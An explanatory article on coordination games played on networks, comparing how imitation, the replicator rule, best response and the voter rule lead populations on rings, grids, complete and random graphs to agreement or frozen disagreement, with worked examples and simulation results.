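# Imitation and coordination on networks: when copying successful neighbours leads to agreement and when it freezes into disagreement

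## Coordination games, copying rules and networks

In a coordination game, each person does best by doing what the others do, and there is more than one choice they could all make. The standard example is two drivers who meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and collide if one keeps right and the other left. Keeping right is no better than keeping left, as long as both drivers do the same. A convention is a shared solution to such a problem. In a large population, each person deals with only some of the others, such as neighbours, colleagues and friends, and often copies one who is doing well. Researchers study when this copying brings the whole population to one convention and when it stops with two still in use.

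### The pure game and the general game

In the simplest version, the pure coordination game, two players each choose A or B. Both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 account of convention around this game, and *Convention for One* (2026) presents it as two drivers choosing a side of the road.

| Own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
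|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria. The entry *Convention* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a Nash equilibrium as an assignment of actions to players in which nobody can gain by deviating alone. A driver who moves to the left while everyone else keeps right is worse off. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which both players toss a coin, but the agents in the network models hold one definite action at a time.

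Often one convention is better than the other. The general coordination game covers this case with two free numbers, S and T:

| Own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | S |
| B | T | 0 |

S is what an A-player earns from a partner who plays B, and T is what a B-player earns from a partner who plays A. With S below 0 and T below 1, matching is the best reply to either action, so all-A and all-B are both equilibria. Fixing the payoffs for matching at 1 for A and 0 for B loses almost no generality. If a symmetric coordination game pays a for A against A, b for A against B, c for B against A and d for B against B, with a larger than d, then subtracting d from every payoff and dividing by a − d gives the table above, with S = (b − d)/(a − d) and T = (c − d)/(a − d). Raducha and San Miguel (2022), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, use this rescaling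 to study all such games at once. It doesn't cover the pure coordination game, where a equals d and the division would be by zero.

A is the payoff-dominant convention of the general game because everyone earns 1 if all play A and 0 if all play B, but A may not be the safer choice. An action is risk-dominant if it has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to play A or B. Against such a partner, A earns (1 + S)/2 on average and B earns T/2, so B is risk-dominant when T > S + 1.

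On a graph with S on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis, the general coordination game occupies the region where S < 0 and T < 1. The diagonal line T = S + 1 divides this region in two. Below the line, A is both better and safer. Above it, where most of the interesting cases are, one action is better and the other is safer.

The stag hunt, which goes back to a story of Rousseau's, sits in the square where S lies between −1 and 0 and T between 0 and 1. Hunters do best if they all go after the stag, but a lone stag hunter gets nothing, while anyone can catch a hare alone. The line cuts this square in half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives payoffs of 2 for a joint stag, 0 for a lone stag hunter and 1 for a hare. Rescaled, these give S = −1 and T = 0, a corner of the square that lies on the line, since both actions earn an average of 1 against a coin-tossing partner.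 *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) uses the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 (in the order a, b, c, d), which give S = −1 and T = 0.5, above the line. Here A earns an average of 2 against the coin-tosser and B earns 2.5, although players earn twice as much when everyone plays A as when everyone plays B.

The same arithmetic works when a player's partners are not evenly split. If a share x of them plays A, then A earns x + (1 − x)S per partner and B earns xT. The two payoffs are equal at x = S/(S + T − 1). In the game of Mohammadi and colleagues this threshold is 2/3, so A earns more than B only when more than two thirds of a player's partners play A. The threshold is above one half exactly when B is risk-dominant.

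### From two players to a network

On a network, each agent plays the game with all its neighbours and must use the same action against each of them, a constraint that Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2012) state explicitly in *Social and strategic imitation*. The agent's payoff is the sum of what it earns in these games. In the general game, an agent with n neighbours playing A and m playing B earns n + mS if it plays A, and nT if it plays B.

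Since the payoffs are totals, an agent can earn a lot just by having many links. In the pure game, an agent with ten neighbours earns 5 if it matches half of them. Suppose one of the other five has four neighbours and matches its other three. It earns only 3, so if it compares totals it may copy the agent with ten links, after which it matches one partner instead of three. Differences in the number of links also limit the rescaling above. Adding 1 to every payoff in the table gives ten extra points to the agent with ten links and four to the agent with four, which can change who looks successful. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, therefore claim that the rescaling leaves the copying rules unaffected only for networks where all agents have the same number of links.

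### Four rules for changing one's action

The rules differ first of all in what an agent has to know.

Under the voter rule it needs to see the action of one neighbour, whom it picks at random and copies. Earnings play no part.

Under the replicator rule, the agent again picks one neighbour at random, but it must also know both their payoffs. If the neighbour earned more, the agent copies it with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by a constant Φ, the largest difference that the game and the number of links allow. Otherwise, nothing happens. In the pure game, Φ is the larger of the two agents' degrees (numbers of links). In the stag hunt, it is that number times 1 − S, by the formula of Roca and colleagues. The rule is named after the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, which describes a very large population in which everyone meets everyone. In that equation, the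 share x of A-players changes at the rate x(1 − x) times the difference between the average payoffs of A and B. The rule reproduces the equation's outcomes when all agents are linked to one another.

Under unconditional imitation, an agent compares the payoffs of all its neighbours and copies the strategy of the neighbour with the highest payoff, if that payoff is higher than the agent's own. The agent doesn't need to know the payoff table or why that neighbour did well.

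An agent using best response needs to know the payoff table and the current actions of all its neighbours, but not anyone's earnings. It calculates what A and B would each earn against those actions and chooses the better one. Economists call the rule myopic because the agent does not consider that its neighbours may change their actions too. *Evolutionary network games* (2014) ranks best response as more cognitively demanding than the replicator rule. It is less clear where unconditional imitation ranks, because it requires more observation than best response but less understanding.

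An example shows how much the four can differ. One agent plays A and has five neighbours, each of whom also has five links. The table gives their payoffs in the pure game and in a stag hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.7, where B is risk-dominant.

| | Action | Partners on A | Partners on B | Payoff, pure game | Payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Neighbour 1 | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
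| Neighbour 2 | A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Neighbour 3 | A | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Neighbour 4 | B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Neighbour 5 | B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |

In the pure game, the agent switches to B under unconditional imitation, because neighbour 4 earns 4 and the agent earns only 3. Under best response it stays with A, which matches three neighbours, while B would match two. Under the replicator rule it switches only if it picks neighbour 4, which has probability 1/5, and then only with probability (4 − 3)/5, so the overall probability of switching is 1/25. Under the voter rule it switches if it picks either of the two B-players, which has probability 2/5.

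| Probability that the agent switches to B | Pure game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation | 1 | 1 |
| Best response | 0 | 1 |
| Replicator rule | 0.04 | about 0.003 |
| Voter rule | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The imitator makes a mistake here, because switching to B lowers its payoff from 3 to 2 if its neighbours don't change. Neighbour 4 does well because four of its five partners play B, but the imitator does not have those partners. Copying a successful neighbour is a good rule only to the extent that the two have similar surroundings. They do when everyone is linked to everyone, and Raducha and San Miguel point out that unconditional imitation then gives the same result as best response.

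In the stag hunt, best response switches from A to B, because A would earn the agent 3 − 1 = 2 and B would earn 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Three of the five neighbours play A, but that 60% is just below this game's threshold of 62.5%. Unconditional imitation still leads to B, but the agent now copies neighbour 5, who benefits from three partners playing A. Neighbour 4 earns little because B against B yields zero. The voter rule gives the same answer in both games because it ignores payoffs. Given such differences in a single decision, it is less surprising that whole populations under different rules can settle on different conventions.

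### The networks

An agent's degree is its number of links, and the mean degree z is the average over all agents. A network of N agents has Nz/2 links, since each link counts towards two agents' degrees.

In a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other, so each has degree N − 1. In a ring, which economists call the circular city, the agents sit in a circle and each is linked to its k nearest neighbours, half on each side. In a grid, the agents are arranged in two dimensions and each is linked to its nearest neighbours, usually four or eight.

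In a random regular graph, every agent has the same number of neighbours, but they are chosen at random, which makes the graph a useful control. For example, *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) compares a 100 by 100 grid, where each agent has eight neighbours, with a random regular graph that has the same number of agents and neighbours per agent. Any difference in outcome therefore comes from the arrangement of the links rather than their number.

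Agents in an Erdős–Rényi graph also differ in degree. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) builds the graph by drawing Nz/2 links between randomly chosen pairs of agents. Most agents have a degree near the mean, but some have far fewer links, and in a sparse graph a few have none. In a large network, almost 2% of agents have no links at a mean degree of 4, compared with about 3 in 10,000 at a mean degree of 8. An agent without neighbours has nobody to copy, so a graph with such agents would reach complete agreement only by chance.

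The clustering coefficient is the probability that two randomly chosen neighbours of an agent are linked to each other. On a ring where each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side, an agent has four neighbours, which form six pairs. Three of those pairs are linked, so the coefficient is 0.5. Roca and colleagues give a coefficient of 0 for grids with four neighbours per agent and 3/7 for grids with eight. In a large Erdős–Rényi graph, the coefficient is the probability that any two agents are linked, which is about 0.008 for 1,000 agents with mean degree 8.

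Real networks tend to have many more triangles than random graphs. *Random graphs as models of networks* lists a power grid with 4,941 nodes and a clustering coefficient of 0.080, compared with 0.00054 for a random graph of the same size and mean degree. Applying results from random graphs to real social networks therefore requires some care.

### Measuring agreement

The coordination rate is the share of agents who play A, so coordination is complete at 0 or 1. An active link joins two agents who play different actions. The share of active links reflects how the two groups are arranged on the network, which the coordination rate does not. If half the agents play A and the actions are scattered at random, about half of all links are active. If the two groups form solid blocks instead, only the links along the border are active, and their share can be close to zero.

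A state is frozen if no agent would change its action under the given rule, and a frozen state is disordered if both actions survive. Under the voter rule, an agent may change whenever a neighbour plays a different action, so a connected network freezes only in full agreement. Under best response, a frozen state is a Nash equilibrium of the game on the network. Full agreement is always such an equilibrium, but *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) notes that there can also be equilibria in which the population splits into clusters with different actions. Under the two rules that compare earnings, a frozen state need not be an equilibrium, because agents whose neighbours earn no more than they do copy nobody, even if switching would raise their earnings.

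Imitation is not guaranteed to settle in general. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) reports that unconditional imitation is guaranteed to settle if an agent always earns at least as much from a partner who matches it as from one who does not. The pure game meets this condition, but the general game meets it only if T is 0 or less. The guarantee therefore does not cover the stag hunt, where a B-player earns more from an A-player than from another B-player.

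Simulations usually start by assigning each agent A or B with a coin toss and are run many times, and averaging over the runs can mislead. A mean coordination rate of 0.5 over 500 runs of the pure game could come from 250 runs that ended with everyone on A and 250 with everyone on B, which is perfect coordination every time. It could also come from 500 runs that all froze with the population split evenly. Raducha and San Miguel observe that earlier work had reported the average of one half without settling which of these outcomes produced it. They instead plot the whole distribution of final coordination rates, where two peaks at 0 and 1 indicate agreement and a single peak at 0.5 indicates disorder. The share of active links also separates the cases, since it is zero in every run that ends in agreement.

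### Who moves when

Under simultaneous updating, all agents play, compare and then change their actions together. Under one-at-a-time updating, a single agent chosen at random reconsiders its action, and N such moves count as one unit of time, so each agent gets one turn per unit on average. The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose two agents are linked only to each other, one plays A and the other plays B, and both follow best response. If they update together, they swap actions every time and never match. If one updates first, they match and stay matched. Raducha and San Miguel update one agent at a time for this reason. They also let every agent play once before the first change, because starting everyone with a payoff of zero can lead to considerably different results.

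The order of moves seems to matter less for copying rules on grids. Roca and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents with eight neighbours each, updating them either all at once or one at a time. The replicator rule gave very similar outcomes either way. With unconditional imitation, the only important differences appeared in some games where players do better by not matching, and the stag hunt results were much the same.

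## Pairs, chains, grids and complete graphs

On small or very regular networks, one can work out by hand where unconditional imitation stops. This is easy in the pure coordination game because an agent's payoff is the number of its neighbours who play the same action.

### A mismatched pair

In the earlier example of two agents linked only to each other, one plays A and the other B, and both earn 0. Under imitation, each keeps its action because its only neighbour earns no more than it does. The state is frozen, although either agent could raise both payoffs to 1 by switching alone, as the first to move does under best response. The state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and it is the worst outcome the pair could have.

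The replicator rule also fails to bring the pair into agreement, because players never switch when their payoffs are equal. Under the voter rule, the pair agrees after the first move.

### Chains and rings

In a chain, every agent except the two at the ends has two neighbours. Here is a border between a block of A-players and a block of B-players:

| Action | A | A | A | B | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
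| Payoff | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last A-player before the border earns 1. Its neighbours are a B-player who also earns 1 and an A-player who earns 2, so it copies the A-player and stays with A. The first B-player stays with B for the same reason, so the border never moves. Blocks of two agents also last. In the pattern AABBAABB everyone earns 1, so nobody has a better-paid neighbour to copy.

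A lone dissenter switches when its neighbours have partners of their own kind. In the pattern AABAA, the B-player earns 0 and both its neighbours earn 1, so it switches to A at its next turn. In a ring that alternates perfectly between A and B, every agent is a lone dissenter and earns 0, so the ring is frozen.

A single matching pair is enough to undo the alternation. In the pattern AABABA, the first B-player has an A-neighbour who earns 1, and copies that neighbour. The next B-player then also has a neighbour who earns 1 and switches to A, and this continues along the chain. If an alternating stretch has AA at one end and BB at the other, agents switch from both ends until the two blocks meet, at a point that depends on the order of moves.

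Once two neighbours on a ring match, neither changes again. Each earns at least 1, while a neighbour of the other kind earns at most 1 because it mismatches with one of its two partners. A ring that starts with both a pair AA and a pair BB must therefore end in disagreement. It can end with everyone on A only if it starts with no two B-players side by side.

It follows that if each agent on a ring starts with a coin toss, the ring reaches agreement with a probability of about 24% for 10 agents, 3% for 20, and one in 800 million for 100. In a long ring, half of all links initially join agents who match. Going round the ring from one matching pair, the next matching pair is of the other kind with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Exactly one border survives between two matching pairs of different kinds, so 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of links stay active and the average block has six members, whatever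 the order of moves.

Each switch on a ring joins a lone agent to the blocks on either side of it, so the number of blocks falls by two. A ring of N agents therefore stops after at most N/2 switches.

### Square grids

On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, a straight border is frozen too. Each agent on the border matches three neighbours and earns 3, while the neighbour behind it, on its own side, matches all four and earns 4. The border agent's most successful neighbour is again one of its own kind, so it doesn't switch.

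A corner is less clear-cut. The table shows part of a grid in which a large rectangle of A-players lies among B-players. The rectangle's top left corner is in row 2, column 2. Each cell gives an agent's action and payoff.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | B, 4 | B, 3 | B, 3 | B, 3 |
| Row 2 | B, 3 | A, 2 | A, 3 | A, 3 |
| Row 3 | B, 3 | A, 3 | A, 4 | A, 4 |
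| Row 4 | B, 3 | A, 3 | A, 4 | A, 4 |

The corner agent earns 2 and all four of its neighbours earn 3. Two of them play A and two play B, so "copy the best-paid neighbour" doesn't determine its next action. In *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017) have the agent keep its action if players of both kinds tie for the highest payoff. Under that rule the corner agent doesn't switch, and the whole rectangle is frozen.

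Letting the agent pick one of the tied neighbours at random instead makes little difference. Sooner or later the corner agent switches to B. The two B-players next to it then earn 4, so it has no reason to switch back. The A-players on either side of the corner drop to 2, but each still has an A-playing neighbour who earns 4, so they keep playing A. A rectangle at least three agents wide therefore loses only its four corner agents.

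Small islands do disappear. In a 2 by 2 block of A-players, each member earns 2 and sees B-players who earn 3. A line of A-players one agent wide also disappears. The smallest island that survives whatever the tie rule is a cross of five agents, one in the middle and four around it. The middle agent earns 4, and the others earn only 1 each but see the middle agent earning 4. No smaller island is sure to survive, because an A-player in the top row of an island always has a B-player above it who earns 3. That A-player is sure to keep playing A only if it has an A-playing neighbour who earns 4, which requires at least five A-players because that neighbour's own four neighbours must all play A.

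In a grid of 75 by 75 agents who each choose their starting convention by coin toss, the expected number of A-crosses is 5,625/32, or about 176, and the expected number of B-crosses is the same, so disagreement is almost certain. Vilone and colleagues found the same in simulations. Under unconditional imitation alone, both chains and grids froze with the two conventions side by side, but mixing in any amount of random copying led them to agreement.

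### Complete graphs

In a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other agent and can see what they all earn. If a agents play A and b agents play B, each A-player earns a − 1 and each B-player earns b − 1, so the larger group earns more. If all agents update together, the whole minority switches in one round, as Vilone and colleagues report. If they update one at a time, each switch enlarges the majority, so every minority agent switches at its first turn. With 1,000 agents, the last minority agent gets its first turn after nearly seven units of time on average.

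The exception is an exact tie. If half the agents play A and half play B, all earn N/2 − 1 and nobody switches. This can happen only with an even number of agents. If each agent's starting action is chosen by coin toss, the probability of a tie is about 25% for 10 agents and 2.5% for 1,000. The tie is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent who switched would match N/2 others instead of N/2 − 1. The same is true of the mismatched pair, which is a complete graph with two agents. Once a single agent has switched for any reason, the rest of its former group follows.

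### Why clusters stop the copying

An agent changes its action only if a neighbour playing the other action earns more than it does and more than any neighbour who shares its action. On chains and grids, agents who match their neighbours form clusters, which make such a neighbour hard to find. The agents with the most matches are in the interior of a cluster. Agents outside the cluster observe only those on its border, who earn less because some of their links cross the border.

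Suppose every agent in a network has the same number of links, k, and some agent and all its neighbours play A. That agent earns k, the highest payoff possible. Each of its neighbours can see this, and any B-player they can see earns at most k − 1, because that B-player has at least one partner who plays A. So none of these k + 1 agents ever switches, regardless of what happens elsewhere or the order of moves. If one such group plays A and another plays B, the network can never reach agreement.

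On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, such a group is a cross of five agents. On a ring where each agent has k neighbours, it is k + 1 agents in a row, so long blocks are stable for any k short of a complete graph. In a complete graph, the group would be the entire population, so groups of different kinds cannot coexist.

The argument also suggests why more links should help agents reach agreement. If a coin toss sets each agent's starting action, the probability that an agent and all its k neighbours start with A is (1/2)^(k+1), so each further link halves it. The expected number of such agents among 1,000 is 31 when k is 4, about 2 when k is 8 and 0.015 when k is 15. Agreement is still not guaranteed, because neighbourhoods in which everyone plays A can also form later, as agents copy one another.

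Unequal numbers of links weaken the protection. Suppose three A-players are all linked to each other, four B-players are all linked to each other, and one link joins the two groups. Everyone matches most of their neighbours, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the A-player on the connecting link earns 2 and sees the B-player at the other end earning 3, so it switches to B and then earns 1. The two remaining A-players also earn 1 each, so they see no neighbour doing better and stay with A. The player that switched would earn 2 by going back, but it stays with B because it sees a B-player who now earns 4. Imitation has moved the population from a Nash equilibrium to a frozen state that is not a Nash equilibrium.

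Vilone and colleagues combine the two extremes in an approximate model of a population of many fully connected groups, whose members also have some links to other groups. Under unconditional imitation, the members of each group come to agree with each other. If the population as a whole is evenly split, each group adopts the action that most of its members started with, and different groups can keep different conventions.

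### When imitation must come to rest

All the examples so far eventually stop changing. Cao, Riehl and Ramazi (2022), in *The lower convergence tendency of imitators compared to best responders*, proved that this must happen on every network if each agent earns more from a partner who plays the same action than from one who plays the other. The agents can have different payoff tables. They must move one at a time, but *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* notes that any order works, including a fixed rotation, as long as every agent keeps getting turns.

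The usual way to prove that switching ends is to find a potential function, a quantity that moves in the same direction with every switch. The population has a finite number of states, so this quantity cannot keep moving forever. In the pure game, the list of all payoffs, sorted from highest to lowest, works as a potential function.

Suppose an agent copies a neighbour who earns M, the highest payoff the agent can see. That neighbour gains a matching partner and now earns M + 1. The neighbours who played the agent's old action now earn less, but none of them earned more than M before the switch. Agents who earned more than M are not neighbours of the switching agent, so their payoffs stay the same. The number of agents earning more than M therefore rises by at least one, and the sorted list of payoffs moves up in dictionary order, where the first entry that differs decides the ranking. This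 happens at every switch, so the population can never return to an earlier state.

The proof shows only that switching eventually stops. Individual payoffs, and even the total, may still fall along the way. In the example with three A-players and four B-players, the only switch lowered the total payoff from 18 to 16.

A second line of proof starts from Riehl and colleagues' result that if some B-players switched to A, no A-player would earn less and no B-player would earn more. An agent who was about to choose A would therefore still choose it. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* uses this kind of property to prove that the population comes to rest with probability 1 if the order of moves is random. It is enough to show that from every state some finite sequence of moves leads to rest, because a random order will eventually contain that sequence.

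With two actions, it is easy to construct a sequence of switches that ends with nobody wanting to switch. First, only agents who want to switch from B to A get turns, until there are none left. Then only agents who want to switch from A to B get turns, again until there are none left. These later switches make B look better and A look worse, so they cannot make anyone want to go back to A. When they are over, nobody wants to switch. The sequence has at most 2N switches.

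This proof is weaker in one respect, because it needs the random order. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* gives the example of three agents in a circle, each of whom always copies the next one. This rule has the required property, but if the agents start with A, B, A and take turns in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, they cycle through the same six states forever. However, the proof also covers populations in which some agents imitate and others use best response, provided that a player earns more if its partner matches it and also earns more if it matches its partner.

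The pure game meets the condition of Cao and colleagues, but the stag hunt does not, because in the stag hunt a B-player earns more from an A-player than from another B-player. Copying a successful B-player can therefore lower that player's payoff. With T = 0.7, a B-player with four partners on A earns 2.8. If one partner copies it, its payoff falls to 2.1, and if all four do, its payoff falls to 0. The sorted list of payoffs can therefore move down as well as up, so the proof no longer rules out a return to an earlier state.

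Cao and colleagues show that large classes of networks with agents who do not meet the condition never settle, even when all agents have the same payoffs. Some stag hunts may still settle without the condition, but convergence is no longer guaranteed in general.

*Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) gives an example in which some orders of moves lead to endless switching. It has 100 agents on a complete graph with four payoff tables, and 82 of the agents do better by not matching their partners. Starting with 35 agents on the first action, one order of moves brought the population to rest after 59 steps, with 15 agents on that action. Under other orders from the same starting state, the number of agents on the first action fluctuated endlessly between 37 and 63.

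On a complete graph, the population can keep changing for ever only if it includes agents of this kind. Fu and Ramazi prove that the population always comes to rest if everyone plays a coordination game, which they define to include the stag hunt. For it to fluctuate for ever, A would have to become the best-paid action again whenever the number of A-players fell to some lower limit, and B whenever it rose to some upper limit. Coordination payoffs can't produce both limits, even if they differ from agent to agent.

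When all agents have the same payoffs, this happens because each additional A-player raises the payoff of A relative to B by 1 − S − T, which is positive in every coordination game. Whichever action earns more therefore gains players, and its advantage grows. With 100 agents, S = −0.5 and T = 0.7, A-players earn more than B-players only when there are at least 64 of them, so everyone ends up playing A if at least 64 agents start with A, and B otherwise.

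## Two equally good conventions on random networks

Imitation almost always ends in disagreement on long rings and large grids, and almost always in agreement on complete graphs. In a population of 1,000, an agent has four or eight links on a grid and 999 in a complete graph. Raducha and San Miguel looked for the number of links between these at which agreement becomes possible. They studied the pure coordination game on random regular graphs, where links are placed at random and the number per agent can be raised step by step.

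### Results for 1,000 agents

For each degree up to 60, they ran the game 500 times under unconditional imitation, the replicator rule and best response. Agents started with A or B with equal probability and updated one at a time. The convergence theorem above implies that every run under imitation must eventually freeze. The table shows how the runs ended.

| Degree | Unconditional imitation | Replicator rule | Best response |
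|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Even split | Even split | Even split |
| 4 | Even split | Agreement in some runs, even split in others | Agreement |
| 5 to 8 | Even split | Agreement | Agreement, but some even splits at 5 and 7 |
| 9 to 14 | Even split in some runs, a clear majority in others | Agreement | Agreement, but some even splits at 9 and 11 |
| 15 | First runs with full agreement | Agreement | Agreement |
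| 16 to 60 | Runs cluster at or near agreement, but some freeze well short of it | Agreement | Agreement |

Under imitation, the population stays split roughly in half up to degree 8, although the final coordination rate varies more from run to run as the degree rises. At degree 9, some runs end with a clear majority, at a coordination rate of about 0.2 or 0.8. These majorities grow with the degree, and from about degree 15 some runs reach full agreement, at a rate of 0 or 1. Frozen disagreement is still possible at degree 60, where each agent observes 6% of the population.

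The other two rules need only four links per agent. From degree 5 on, the replicator rule led to agreement every time, but best response was less reliable at small odd degrees. Raducha and San Miguel attribute this to the regularity of the graph, since the difference between odd and even degrees disappears on Erdős–Rényi graphs. Ties probably contribute too, because an agent with an even number of neighbours can be indifferent between A and B, which may let the border between the two groups shift, while an agent with an odd number always has a strict majority to follow.

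This ranking is surprising given the information each rule uses. Imitators observe all their neighbours, while agents following the replicator rule observe one at a time, yet imitators need more than twice as many links before they begin to move away from an even split.

On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the change begins at a lower mean degree, 6 instead of 9 for imitation and 3 instead of 4 for the replicator rule. For imitation, a likely reason is that degrees are unequal. The neighbours of an agent with many links tend to copy it, so a few such agents can tip a large part of the population towards one action. Under best response, some runs on these graphs still froze in disagreement at mean degrees up to 9.

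### Locating the transition

Raducha and San Miguel located the transition to agreement by looking at the distribution of the 500 final coordination rates at each degree. They placed it at the lowest degree where the distribution is no longer a single peak at 0.5. That degree is 4 for both the replicator rule and best response, and 9 for imitation.

They also measured the convergence time, which is how long the population takes to freeze, and found that it peaks at the same degrees. A peak there is plausible because agents with few links get stuck after a small number of switches, while with many links one action soon gains a lead and the other agents follow. In between, neither happens quickly. The one exception is that best response takes longer to converge at degree 2 than at degree 4. Raducha and San Miguel set this case aside because a random regular graph of degree 2 is a ring or a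 few separate rings.

Imitation therefore starts to produce majorities at degree 9 and reaches full agreement only at higher degrees. Under the replicator rule, majorities and full agreement appear at nearly the same degree. All its runs end near 0.5 at degree 3, and all end at 0 or 1 at degree 5. At degree 4, some end near 0.5 and others at 0 or 1, with hardly any in between.

Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition, and Raducha and San Miguel use the term for the replicator rule and best response. They describe the transition under imitation as continuous, because the side peaks start at about 0.2 and 0.8 and move outwards as the degree rises. Even above degree 15, these peaks are much wider than under the other rules, and some runs still end between them. Both terms apply only loosely, because the degree of a regular graph must be a whole number, which leaves nothing to simulate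 between 3 and 4, and because a population of 1,000 blurs any sharp transition.

### How the two actions are arranged

The share of active links helps to tell whether an evenly split population has sorted itself into two camps or remains mixed.

At degree 1, the network consists of separate pairs. Mismatched pairs stay mismatched under imitation and the replicator rule, so half of all links remain active, while best response leaves none active. At degree 2, the simulated share of active links under imitation falls below 0.2, consistent with the value of 1/6 calculated above for long rings. Blocks of matching neighbours form easily at this degree because each agent has only two neighbours.

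As the degree increases further, the share of active links under imitation rises again. It peaks at degree 7 and declines once some runs begin to produce majorities. Raducha and San Miguel conclude that the two actions are well mixed in the network until then. Their plots of single runs at degree 7 fit this conclusion. Few agents switch before the population freezes, which leaves little time for the two actions to separate, and the coordination rate hardly moves from 0.5.

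A random network of this density almost certainly cannot be divided into two equal, nearly separate camps. With 1,000 agents and degree 8, there are 4,000 links and fewer than 2^1000 ways to split the agents evenly between A and B. For any one of these splits, the number of active links in a randomly drawn network behaves much like the number of heads in 4,000 coin tosses. The probability of fewer than 21% heads is less than 1 in 2^1000, so it is very unlikely that any even split has so few active links. By contrast, two straight borders can divide a 100 by 100 grid that wraps around at the edges into equal halves. If each agent has eight neighbours, only 600 of the 40,000 links (1.5%) cross the borders.

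On the grid, copying stopped mainly because of solid blocks. In an evenly split random network of degree 8, agents have on average at least 1.7 neighbours who play the other action, so what the agents observe must explain the frozen state.

### Why agents keep an action that pays less

Consider an A-player with eight neighbours, three of whom play A and five B.

| | Action | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
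| The agent | A | 3 |
| Three neighbours | A | 6, 4, 2 |
| Five neighbours | B | 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 |

Switching to B would raise the agent's payoff from 3 to 5. The agent can see that three of its B-playing neighbours earn more than it does, but its best-paid neighbour is an A-player who earns 6. The agent copies that neighbour, so it keeps playing A for as long as the neighbour remains the best paid. The neighbour earns 6 because six of its own eight neighbours play A, which does not raise the agent's payoff.

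Under best response, the agent would switch at its next turn. Under the replicator rule, it would first have to pick one of the three B-players who earn more than it does. The probability of copying is 2/8 for the one who earns 5 and 1/8 for each of the two who earn 4. The agent's probability of switching is therefore 1/8 × (2/8 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/16 per turn, so it eventually switches if nothing else changes.

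The same difference holds for whole populations. Under the replicator rule, a state is frozen only if the two agents on every active link earn the same, because otherwise the one earning less would eventually copy the other. Under imitation, large differences across active links can persist, as long as every agent with a neighbour who earns more than it does also has a highest-earning neighbour who shares its action. Every state that is frozen under the replicator rule is therefore also frozen under imitation, but many states that are frozen under imitation are not frozen under the replicator rule.

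The requirement of equal payoffs is hard to meet when agents have many links. If A and B are scattered at random on a network of degree 8, the two agents on an active link have only a 21% chance of earning the same, and all of the about 2,000 active links would have to meet the requirement. It is easier to meet at degree 3, for example when every agent on the border has exactly one partner of the other kind, since both ends of each active link then earn 2. This helps to explain why the replicator rule gets stuck at degree 3 but hardly ever at higher degrees.

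### Frozen runs on dense networks

Much of the disorder at low degree comes from the protected groups described above, in which an agent and all its neighbours play the same action. A population that starts with at least one such group for each action can never agree. The next table gives the expected number of agents who start with A and whose neighbours all start with A, and the approximate probability that a population of 1,000 agents starts with at least one protected group for each action.

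| Degree | Expected number for A | Probability of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.9 | 96% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 74% |
| 9 | 0.98 | 39% |
| 12 | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| 15 | 0.015 | 0.02% |

At degree 7, agreement is already impossible by chance in nearly every run before anyone has moved. The probability of this falls steeply around degree 9, where the first majorities appear, and is negligible by degree 15. In the runs that freeze at degree 30 or 60, the groups must therefore form during the run.

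They can do so because an agent's payoff rises when its neighbours copy it. At degree 30, an average agent starts with 15 matching neighbours, but the luckiest of 1,000 agents has 23 or 24. Each neighbour that copies this agent adds to its payoff and makes the remaining neighbours more likely to copy it too. Unless they copy an agent with a higher payoff that plays the other action, all 30 eventually match it and the group is protected. Two such groups with different actions can coexist only if they have no member in common. Two randomly chosen agents share on average 0.06 neighbours at degree 8, 0.9 at degree 30 and 3.5 at degree 60, so a second group is harder to form when agents have more links.

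In the supplement to a later study, *Network coevolution drives segregation and enhances Pareto optimal equilibrium selection* (2022), González Casado, Sánchez and San Miguel repeated the pure-game simulations on Erdős–Rényi graphs, again with 500 runs. Under imitation, the proportion of runs that ended in full agreement rose with the mean degree and reached 79% at a mean degree of 30. Under the replicator rule, nearly all runs reached full or almost full agreement from a mean degree of 4. Full agreement can't be expected at that density because some agents have no links. The results agree with the earlier ones, but they are not an independent replication because San Miguel worked on both studies.

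The main paper, by González Casado and colleagues, also has evidence on the size of a surviving minority. Its agents occasionally replace a link to a partner who plays the other action. When this is rare, the outcome depends mostly on the copying. Most imitation runs with 1,000 agents and a mean degree of 30 then end in agreement. In the rest, the network typically splits into groups of about 950 and 50 agents, or less often about 900 and 100.

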